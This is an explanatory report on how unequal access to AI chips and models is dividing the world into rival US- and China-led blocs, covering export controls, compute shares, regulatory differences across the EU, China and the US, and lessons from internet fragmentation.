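# Rival AI blocs and unequal access to computing power: how the division works and whether it can last

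## Compute, frontier models and what it would mean for access tiers to last

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, and a few countries and companies hold nearly all of them. The United States and China together have more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power. Since October 2022 the US government has broadly restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which require a government licence before a good, software or technology goes to certain countries or users. It has also tried to limit how many chips other countries may buy, and American companies decide who may use their strongest models. China has responded with its own chips, partners and restrictions. These measures create access tiers, which are classes of countries, firms or users that get the same terms of access to chips or models. Two blocs are forming around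 these tiers. A bloc is a group of states, often with firms, that shares AI inputs or rules among its members and withholds some from others. Whether this arrangement can last depends to a surprising degree on physical facts about how people make and run AI models.

### Training a model and running it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. The other technical ingredients are data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) likens compute to an engine and data to its fuel.

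In training, chips pass huge quantities of text or other data through a model and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train. Developers spend on this scale because more compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found that a model's average error falls smoothly, along a power law, as compute, data and model size grow. The law predicts average error well but is less reliable for predicting whether a model will manage a particular task. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. The computation available per dollar doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from firms buying more chips.

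Running one copy of a finished model, which engineers call inference, may take only a few dozen chips, but a service with millions of users needs many thousands. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half to serve its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of the public numbers on the subject come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the inputs to AI.

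A government without many chips cannot train a frontier model or offer one to a whole population, but it might still run a few copies of somebody else's. A model's weights are a file, and whoever has the file can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, and a spy or hacker can steal weights that are not published.

### From lithography machine to data centre

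The supply chain begins in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon. No other company makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

The machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The most important is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of AI chips; Google, Amazon and AMD also design their own. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the design process takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, and produces a set of files for the foundry. TSMC then builds the chips on thin discs of very pure silicon and joins them to high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea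 and Micron in the United States. The finished chips go into data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of these chips, and all but Meta rent computing power to others. The chain ends with the model developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Market shares along this chain depend on what is counted. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market for all kinds of chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). But it makes nearly all leading AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei, which lost access to TSMC and builds its chips through a separate supply chain. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of graphics processors for data centres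 above 90%. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing capacity at about two thirds, because Google and Amazon use large numbers of their own chips, which are not graphics processors.

Each of these narrow stages is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control it that they can cut others off. Scarcity adds to their power. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, and new factories take years to build. A buyer refused by the main suppliers therefore cannot simply turn to another.

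### Who holds the compute

"Share of compute" can refer to where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them, and Epoch AI estimates each separately. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives shares by country, based on customs records and domestic production figures, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers ownership. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* each give another count.

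| Share | What the number covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 72%, China about 10% | Where AI compute has ended up since 2022, including chips China makes itself | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Five US firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle) 71% | Ownership, whoever rents the chips and wherever they stand | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Google alone about 25% | Ownership | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
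| Chinese companies just over 5% | Ownership, without smuggled chips or computing rented abroad | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| China about 11% | Epoch AI's ownership data, measured in gigawatts of power | Undated | Europe 2031 |
| United States about 75%, China 15% | Performance of the supercomputers in one dataset | April 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

The Chinese figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI usually counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same peak speed on paper. If China's share is twice as large in gigawatts as in H100-equivalents, its chips do less computing per watt. Smuggling explains some of the remaining difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate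 is about 3% of the world's stock, enough to raise the ownership figure from 5% to 8%. In counts that cover both countries, the American share is five to seven times the Chinese share.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all the compute they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, though these estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. The total is about 6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so these five leading American developers were using perhaps a third of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising systems, search and other uses.

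These numbers go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

### Why governments control chips

Governments that want to slow a rival's AI, or watch over their own, have mostly tried to control chips, though they could in principle target data, algorithms, finished models or skilled people. The standard explanation for this choice comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes. They credit a 2018 work by Tim Hwang with raising the idea early, and they base their case on four properties.

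Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on four properties: detectability, excludability, countability and concentration of supply. A cluster of 20,000 H100s is detectable because it draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in an industrial building with its own cooling and power supply. Compute is excludable because users must have the chips or rent them, and whoever has the chips can cut off access. Two users also cannot use the same processing time at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. (The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.) Inspectors can count chips, whose speeds are published, and very few suppliers make them. Sastry and colleagues rate data and algorithms low on detectability, and a trained model low on both detectability and countability.

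These properties hold only to a degree, and some are weakening. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its owner runs inside. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability every year, and training spread over several sites would be harder to detect. Some dangerous abilities may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Sastry and colleagues concede all this, but reply that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls while the compute needed for the frontier rises, so chip controls should continue to limit who can build the strongest models as long as larger training runs keep producing better ones. That argument is sound for the frontier, but it offers little reassurance about any particular dangerous ability,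 which will sooner or later require much less compute.

Armed forces and intelligence services care about access to chips and models because both have civilian and military uses. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) notes that commercial models can be used for drone operations or cyber warfare, and thinks perhaps only nuclear technology has combined economic and military value to the same degree. A model that can repair software can also help an attacker break into it. States depend on private firms for these systems. Intelligence services also care about model weights, because a rival that steals a copy gets the result of an enormous training run without needing the chips used to train it.

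### A test of stability

A system of tiers can stay on the books for years and do nothing. For it to last in a sense worth caring about, three conditions have to hold:

1. Outsiders lack another route. A country or firm in a low tier cannot reach comparable capability some other way, at a cost and delay it would tolerate.
2. Insiders gain by keeping the rules. Members do better by complying than by leaking chips and models or by joining both sides.
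3. The state that sets the tiers keeps to them.

Whether the condition about outsiders is met depends on how "comparable" and "tolerate" are interpreted. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months, slightly more than in October 2025. That delay hardly matters to a tax office that wants help drafting letters, but it could matter a great deal to a military planner who expects the other side to find software flaws first. For a country short of chips, four months is the minimum delay, because it still has to run the models it downloads. Building a rival supply chain would take far longer, judging by how long lithography took. But denying access makes building one more attractive, as Sastry and colleagues warn, so a strict ranking may hold well for some years and then break down.

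Weymouth describes a bargain inside each bloc in which states bring money, energy or looser regulation and receive chips, technology and market access. He also notes that a state can belong to several blocs at once. If it can join both Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, and WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China promotes, without penalty, then membership shows little about whether it will keep either side's rules. Firms are also part of these blocs, and their interests differ from their governments' because a chip company loses revenue on every sale its government forbids.

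Steady rules matter because members make long commitments. A country that builds a data centre around American chips needs replacements and spare parts for years. US rules have not been steady. Washington tightened its chip controls on China in 2023, extended them to another Nvidia chip in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. It also dropped its three-tier chip rule of 2025 within months. Some change is unavoidable because chips get faster by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a fixed speed limit would soon cover ordinary hardware. Whether countries can predict their own rank therefore matters more than whether the technical thresholds move. A country that cannot predict its rank has good reason to keep a second supplier, and that weakens its interest in following the rules.

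This evidence bears on whether the tiers will last, but it does not settle whether they are a good idea. Weymouth fears a hierarchy in which a few states and firms control the frontier and everyone else has less sovereignty. Such a hierarchy could be very stable, and its stability would be part of the problem. Someone else might think that tiers are the best available protection against the spread of dangerous models and still expect smuggling and open weights to weaken them.

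## Explanations of why AI governance is dividing

Access tiers are only one part of what writers on AI governance call fragmentation. The word can mean that laws differ, so that an employer may use software that reads its workers' emotions in one country but not in another. It can mean that technology differs, so that chips, models and software built in one country stop working with those built elsewhere. Or it can mean unequal access, when some countries can buy the chips and use the models and others cannot. Any of these can happen without the others. Two countries could pass identical AI laws while one had a thousand times as many chips, and a country with unusual laws could run the same models as everybody else. Much of the disagreement about whether fragmentation matters comes from people using the word differently.

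### One company under three sets of rules

Apple sells phones in the European Union, China and the United States. It builds Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that can write text and make images, into these phones.

In Europe these features come under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that the law sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and puts heavy duties on high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications. Helping someone write an email is not high-risk, but transparency duties still apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI and put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video it generates, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要”* ("The EU's conditional need",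 2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

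China requires generative AI services to register before they launch publicly. The cyberspace regulator registered Apple's service, which Alibaba and Baidu support, in July 2026 (iClarified, *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China*, 2026). Alibaba's models were cleared in October, nearly two years after Apple launched the features elsewhere (Tate, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, 2026). Apple's AI in China therefore depends on a Chinese company's models.

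In the United States most of the rules come from individual states. California has a law on disclosing training data and another, SB 53, for developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Stricter duties apply if such a developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The law firm Freshfields says developers covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on models is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is a "systemic risk" in the EU but falls below SB 53's threshold. The American rules may also change soon. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) describes how states have kept regulating despite a warning from President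 Trump. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

These differences in rules matter less in practice than they appear to. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, written by lawyers who advise companies on such rules, finds a "striking resemblance" between California's transparency laws and the EU's, close enough for a firm to run one compliance programme for both. An analyst named Hoffman told TechTarget in 2025 that training a separate model for each market would cost far too much. Apple avoided that cost in China by using a model that someone else had already trained. On this evidence, the differences between California and Europe mostly mean more paperwork for a firm, while entering China can mean changing the product.

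Chinese developers of open-weight models have a harder problem than Apple, which can satisfy every government by spending money and waiting, because complying with one government's rules may displease another. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, but no leading Chinese model developer did. Developers who publish their weights are still subject to the AI Act. According to Huxiu, smaller models released under a free licence are exempt from some documentation, but their makers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations don't get the exemption, and their developers must also test them against attack and report serious incidents. Putting a Chinese model on a European server may count as a technology export under Chinese law,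 and a big push into Europe might provoke Beijing into restricting exports of weights. American rules also affect these developers through the chips they train on.

### Whether the technology itself is splitting

*The AI Triad* (Lin, Hua and Ying, 2026) is one of the first systematic attempts to find out whether national policies are producing different technologies. The researchers, at South China Normal University in Guangzhou, compared policy documents from Washington, Brussels and Beijing with benchmark scores for 13 AI models, data on chip supply chains, patent filings and the publication records of nearly 500,000 research papers. They describe an American system that favours fast innovation, a Chinese one that favours deployment on a huge scale, and a European one that favours governance and safeguards. They expect the differences to harden through path dependence, meaning that early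 choices make later changes difficult. For example, a chip factory takes three to five years to build, and a research culture takes decades.

The benchmark scores fit this conclusion badly. ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* reports scores of 95 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 94 for Anthropic's Claude 3, 90 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 89 for the French model Mistral Large 2. Only six points separate the three regions. Benchmarks also measure how well a model performs, not whether it works with other people's systems. All four models date from 2023 or 2024.

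Companies' choices are better evidence, and they count against divergence. Siemens is building Qwen models into its product-management software. Huxiu reports that a company called Lindy switched entirely from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 and cut its running costs by about 95%. Such a switch would be impossible if Chinese and American models had become incompatible. The case for divergence is stronger for chips, since Huawei already has a separate supply chain, and Lin and colleagues estimate that China's most advanced hardware is two to three years behind. They also argue, reasonably, that working in all three regions raises a company's costs, because it must comply with three sets of rules, may have to maintain parallel systems, and cannot assume that a product built for one region will work in another.

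Lin and colleagues describe three possible futures for the next five years. The systems may drift apart until they are actually incompatible. Governments may compete but agree on technical standards in a few areas, such as safety research. Or a serious AI accident or a geopolitical crisis may force them into hurried coordination. The researchers recommend acting before an accident happens, through minimum standards for interoperability, joint safety research and protected channels for scientific exchange on non-sensitive subjects. They think decisions made in the next 24 to 36 months will probably determine the outcome for decades. That timeframe is best read as a judgement, because it is hard to see how it could be derived from patent counts and benchmark scores.

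### Firms, hubs, rivalry and outlook

Path dependence may explain why a division lasts, but not why governments began one. Weymouth, a scholar at Georgetown University's business school, thinks governments were reacting to private firms. Nvidia owns CUDA, the programming interface that most AI developers use. OpenAI decides by contract who may use its most advanced systems. The rules these firms set apply around the world, though no legislature voted on them. Weymouth calls this infrastructural power, the capacity to govern access to AI by controlling its technical foundations. He calls the firms "digital warlords" because they thrive where public authority is weak and fight over scarce resources, though they do not rule by force.

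International institutions give governments little help against such firms. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules constrain states, and several, such as those protecting intellectual property, strengthen the firms. The WTO's national-security exceptions also cover many of the measures governments take in response. So governments act alone or form what Weymouth calls techno-blocs, alliances that include firms as partners. Large multinationals used to lobby for open trade, but leading AI companies have reason to join a bloc because it can give them markets, resources and stable regulation.

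A government's approach depends on the advantages it has. The United States and China combine export controls with support for their own industries, a combination Weymouth calls AI mercantilism. Gulf states bargain with money and energy. The EU has few leading AI firms but a large, rich market, so it makes compliance with its rules a condition of entry. Its AI Act covers any company that offers AI to EU users, wherever the company is based.

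Weymouth's account explains why companies are parties to so many of these deals and why Europe puts so much effort into regulating the firms of a friendly country, which the other accounts tend to miss. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, which also fits this account. The account is less able to explain the most important measure, the chip controls of October 2022. These were aimed at China, and although Nvidia lost sales because of them, reining in Nvidia was hardly the purpose. Weymouth acknowledges that mercantilism is about constraining rivals, which is a different motive from recovering authority over companies. And because his theory allows governments either to restrain firms or to enlist them, it is hard to think of a policy that would count against it.

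The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman see the same concentration of firms as a source of power for the state with jurisdiction over them, whereas Weymouth treats one company's dominance of a critical input as a problem for governments. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) argued that global networks, such as those for bank payments and internet traffic, tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In AI, the hubs are companies such as Nvidia and the big American cloud providers.

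An episode in June 2026 supports Farrell and Newman's account. The Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and the model Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. Washington later withdrew the controls, but European companies had seen that they could lose a foreign supplier overnight, and President Macron of France complained about it in front of Trump at the G7 summit. Huxiu connects the episode to growing European use of Chinese open-weight models, which no foreign supplier can switch off. Price must explain some of that shift too, given savings like Lindy's. Still, using a hub as a weapon has a weakness, because each use gives outsiders a reason to look for alternatives.

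Aziz Huq, a law professor, puts more weight on rivalry itself. His essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2024), *A World Divided Over Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the hopeful evidence. China, the United States and the EU all signed a statement on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023, and their early regulations had a lot in common. Huq thought that conflict over the things AI depends on would defeat this goodwill:

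- **Chips.** China answered American chip controls in August 2023 with its own controls on gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need. The WTO could do little, because Trump had blocked appointments to its appeals body.
- **Technical standards**, the shared specifications that let parts from different makers work together. After the United States sanctioned Huawei in 2019, China set energy standards for data centres that were incompatible with Western ones. The EU chose three European bodies, and no international ones, to work out what the AI Act's risk-management rules require.
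- **Data and algorithms.** In October 2023 Washington dropped its old demand at the WTO for free flows of data. It wanted AI developers to disclose more at home, while its trade deals forbade other governments to demand source code.

Huq concluded that governments would struggle even to gather information about AI's risks, and that a dangerous model developed in one country could undo another country's precautions.

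His examples are good, but most of them concern the inputs to AI. Governments can fight over gallium and still agree that AI-generated pictures need a label, and Europe, California and China all have rules of that kind. In the abstract of a talk, *The International and Geopolitical Context of AI Regulation*, Huq makes a more cautious claim that is easier to defend. He says regulators may converge on common solutions, though without Europe leading them, and he expects the conflict between the United States and China to strictly limit the overlap.

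Zhang, a researcher at the Institute for China-America Studies, thinks the United States and China want different kinds of international order. The United States puts security first. It sees the most advanced technology as a source of vulnerability, so it cooperates through trusted partners and managed access. China's priority is development, and it stresses spreading the technology and helping poorer countries use it. Zhang sees domestic reasons for both approaches. Beijing has long treated AI as a way to modernise industry, and cheap, open models suit that aim. The United States has struggled to create comparable demand outside its technology sector, so defence and government contracts matter more, and public anxiety about jobs and data centres makes security arguments more appealing.

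This contrast may not reflect a lasting difference in outlook. *Triadic Contest* (Cai, 2026), published three months before Zhang's essay, describes the American model as "innovation-first". Zhang would reply that American policy began with innovation and has shifted over recent months. But an outlook that shifts within months looks more like a response to circumstances than a settled vision of world order. A simpler explanation is that the country with the most chips and the best models gains by restricting them, while the country behind gains by spreading what it has. Zhang partly concedes this, writing that both approaches serve strategic interests and that China is not indifferent to control.

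### Whether fragmentation is a problem

Huq regards fragmentation as a danger, as do Lin and colleagues. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats it as ordinary. It argues that summits may take a long time to produce global rules, and that the rules that matter will develop where banks, hospitals and city governments use AI. It also argues that companies that learn to handle incompatible rules will do well.

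The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The CFR article is explicitly about the adoption of AI, not chips and data centres, and its argument is persuasive for adoption. A hospital in Milan can follow Italian rules on diagnostic software while a hospital in Chengdu follows Chinese ones, and neither group of patients suffers from the difference. Separate rules are less suited to the dangerous models Huq worries about, because the harm from a model that helps people attack computer networks can cross any border.

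The same disagreement exists about institutions. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare one central AI organisation with many scattered ones. A central body has more political weight and saves governments the expense of sending people to many forums, but it may be slow and brittle. It also has to choose between strict rules, which keep countries out, and weak rules, which attract members but achieve little. Having many institutions allows forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body will treat them best. This can undermine good rules, but it can also allow progress on an issue when one body is deadlocked. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, and advised watching whether the scattered institutions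 organise themselves. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick expect there to be many institutions in any case.

The membership dilemma is especially difficult for AI because two rivals hold most of the compute. A strict body cannot govern frontier AI if either rival refuses to join, but one that both accept may not be strict. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the EU nonetheless renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations after the American midterm elections of November 2026. Even a successful pact on safety rules could leave chip controls unchanged, so it might reduce legal fragmentation without making access to compute more equal.

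### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Rivalry and control of hubs best explain the chip controls, while Weymouth's theory better explains European law and deals that include companies. Someone could accept all of these explanations, but they predict different things.

If rivalry between Washington and Beijing is the main cause, controls on chips and models should loosen if relations improve a great deal. If governments are mainly worried about the power of firms, they should keep tightening their hold on AI companies even then. The EU's requests for information and the Senate's draft power to block models are slight evidence for Weymouth's account, since a government might want both even without a foreign rival. But fear of unsafe models would explain them just as well, and none of the four accounts emphasizes that motive.

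Better Chinese chips would provide another test. Once buyers have a good substitute, cutting them off from Nvidia hurts them less, so a government that uses controls as leverage would probably use them less often. A government that wants only to deny its rival anything useful might keep the controls even after they had lost most of their effect.

Comparing technical standards would help in judging Huq's argument. If American and European AI standards differ as much as American and Chinese ones do, geopolitical rivalry cannot be the main reason, and the standards probably differ mainly because of ordinary differences in law and industry.

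Zhang's contrast will face its hardest test if Chinese developers take the lead. A government committed to development would still let them publish their best weights, while one that favoured openness only because it was behind would not. Huxiu reports that Beijing is already considering limits on the export of frontier models. This counts against the view that a commitment to development explains China's openness, though Beijing could consider the limits for years without imposing them.

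## How the internet divided, and which parts of AI can divide the same way

People who expect AI to split into rival systems often cite as a precedent the "splinternet", the division of the internet into national or regional networks with different rules and services. After three decades of government pressure, the internet is less cleanly split than the term suggests, with some parts thoroughly divided and others hardly divided at all.

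The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, run by telephone companies, universities, governments and firms. Mueller points out in *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think* that each operator decides whom to connect to and what traffic to let in. The networks can exchange data because they share rules for addressing and routing, above all the Internet Protocol (IP), which beat its competitors in the early 1990s. Computers in Chengdu and Milan still use the same kinds of address. The divisions lie mostly above these shared rules, in the services people can reach and the places where companies store data, or below them, in the equipment that carries the traffic.

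### Four divisions and what they cost

The Chinese government created the best-known division with a filtering system that outsiders call the Great Firewall. When somebody in China looks up a blocked website, the system returns a forged address, so the site doesn't load. It can also slow a foreign service until people give up on it. China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009, according to *Censorship as a Non-Tariff Barrier to Trade* (Cory, 2020), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Google withdrew its search engine in 2010.

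Cory's think tank, ITIF, estimated that Google lost $32.5 billion in search revenue between 2013 and 2019. That figure depends on how much of the Chinese market Google would have won, which nobody knows. The harm inside China is easier to measure. *Information accessibility and knowledge creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) compared economists in mainland China with those in neighbouring regions. After Google left, the mainland economists' output fell by about 28% relative to the others, and the effect was largest for top scholars. Zheng and Wang made a similar comparison of inventors before and after June 2014, when China blocked Google's remaining services. Chinese inventors began to draw on a narrower range of knowledge, and their inventions lost economic value, although the patents and papers they needed were still online. Beijing accepted these losses for the sake of political control,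 and Chinese firms such as Baidu gained a protected market.

China kept the common base because its economy uses it. In 2018, nine years after China blocked Facebook, Chinese advertisers trying to reach customers abroad were the company's second-largest source of foreign advertising revenue. The shared base also lets China's filtering affect users in other countries. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* describes how China's forged addresses have ended up in the lookup services that Google and Cloudflare run for users elsewhere.

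Many more governments have divided data storage. Data-localisation laws require companies to keep certain records on servers inside the country, or forbid them to send the records abroad. *Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) describes how numerous governments took up the idea after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in June 2013. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for breaking its localisation law. A company that could have served a continent from one data centre must build or rent several, and a small company may stay out of countries with such laws altogether. Democracies divide data storage too. EU Cyber Direct's *Internet fragmentation* observes that Europe promotes an open internet abroad while its own legislation helps to divide it. But localisation laws mostly govern where data may be held, and the data that does cross a border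 still travels by the same protocols.

Both sides divided the market for telecoms equipment. Australia, the United States, Britain and others excluded Huawei from their 5G mobile networks because they feared espionage or sabotage. The US communications regulator put the cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in small carriers' networks at about $5 billion. China had closed its own market earlier. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says Beijing reportedly told Chinese operators to reserve at least 70% of their 4G purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and more than 90% for 5G. Since 2018 the two companies have made roughly half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7. Phones still work on both sides' networks because Chinese and Western companies wrote the 5G standard together.

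Satellite navigation divided in a more benign way. The US military controls GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Russia, the EU and China did not want to depend on it, so they built or maintained GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou. The world now pays for four sets of satellites that do nearly the same job. But the signals are compatible, and a receiver for several systems costs little more than one for GPS alone, so an ordinary phone can use all four and often gets a better position than it would from one.

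### Whether the internet is fragmenting at all

Scholars disagree about whether any of this counts as fragmentation. Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter distinguish fragmentation "of" the internet from fragmentation "on" it. The first affects the underlying infrastructure, so that machines can no longer exchange data reliably, while the second affects what people do over that infrastructure. Most government and commercial restrictions are of the second kind, though some also affect the infrastructure. Drake and his colleagues collected 28 examples, from censorship to restricted hotel Wi-Fi, and concluded that the internet's foundations were still stable.

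Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, doesn't think "fragmentation" is the right word for most of these cases. He prefers "alignment", meaning that governments are trying to make a global network fit their borders. They filter content and keep data at home, but they keep using the Internet Protocol (IP) because a network becomes more useful as more people join it, which economists call a network effect. Mueller thinks network effects have stopped every attempt at a technical break and will continue to do so. Hill, in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, a critical review of Mueller's book, singles out the slow adoption of IPv6 as one of his better pieces of evidence. Engineers have wanted for years to move everyone to this newer version of the protocol, which has far more addresses, but people have little reason to switch to a network that few others use.

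O'Hara and Hall (2020), in *Four Internets*, agree that "fragment" is the wrong word but are less confident that network effects will hold the internet together. They see four political visions competing over one infrastructure. Silicon Valley wants openness, Washington lets companies run their platforms as private property, Brussels wants civil behaviour and privacy, and Beijing wants social order. They treat Russian disinformation as a spoiler because it offers no vision of its own. All four still gain from being connected, but their competition also affects the internet's lower layers. European privacy law, for example, encourages encryption and so affects how applications handle data.

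Iran has since become the hardest case for Mueller's argument. After American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, the authorities cut nearly all international connections while a domestic network kept local services running, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026). Access to the global internet fell to about 1% of its pre-war level, according to measurements reported by the Australian broadcaster SBS (2026). New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* reports that the blackout lasted 88 days, the longest that any country has recorded. During the blackout, the government gave a privileged few access to global platforms. *From War to Sovereignty*, by the internet outage monitor IODA, describes the result as a tiered system and says that online retail collapsed even though some businesses had "Pro" access. Russia is preparing for something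 similar. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that President Putin has tightened his control over internet providers so that state-approved websites stay up during shutdowns.

Mueller could correctly answer that Iran never replaced the common protocols, which made it much easier to reconnect, but this did not help Iranian shopkeepers who were cut off in April. Network effects mean that a country loses something by leaving the shared internet, but a government that fears for its survival may accept the loss.

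### Why a network resists division and a chip does not

Suppose a network of five million people splits into groups of one million and four million. The number of possible pairs falls by about a third. Each person in the small group loses 80% of their possible contacts, compared with 20% for each person in the large group. The smaller side's much greater loss helps explain why so few countries have tried to leave.

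Some contacts are worth more than others. Most people in China mainly want services in Chinese, and their home market is enormous, so losing Facebook hurts them less than the arithmetic implies. A filter can also block newspapers while letting orders for machine parts through. Governments have therefore found that dividing content does fairly little economic damage, while dividing the base does a great deal.

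Economists call a chip a rival good because one person's use of it prevents another's. If the US government stops a shipment to Shanghai, the buyer loses computing power and Nvidia loses a sale, but a data centre in Texas runs as before. Its owner may benefit, because more chips are left to buy. Apart from the seller, hardly anyone in the group that still has access has a reason to object.

American chip controls also differ from most internet controls because they limit what another country can get, whereas China's Great Firewall limits what enters China itself. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler argues that governments have also used internet fragmentation against other countries, to "make others' gardens worse" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Internet Fragmentation’s Outward Turn*, 2025). Her point makes the internet a closer precedent for AI than the Great Firewall alone would suggest.

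### AI, layer by layer

A part of AI should split most easily when one actor can control it and its users lose little from the separation. Both conditions vary a good deal from one part to another.

| Layer | Can one actor control it? | Do users lose by separation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Largely, through a few suppliers | They pay more for computing but can still exchange data |
| Data centres | Partly; the host country, operator and chip supplier each have a hold | Little, beyond the cost of duplication |
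| Software for programming chips | Yes, where one chipmaker owns it | A lot, because code and skills do not transfer easily |
| Models | Closed models yes, published weights no | They lose choice and may pay more |
| Applications | Each government can, at home | A lot if the application connects people, otherwise little |
| Standards | Rarely | A lot |

Chips are the part of AI best suited to division, though separation is expensive. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei's flagship server system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. Neither side controls everything that goes into hardware. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials, but foreign companies still sell about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment bought in China. A complete break would therefore hurt hardware makers long before it hurt users.

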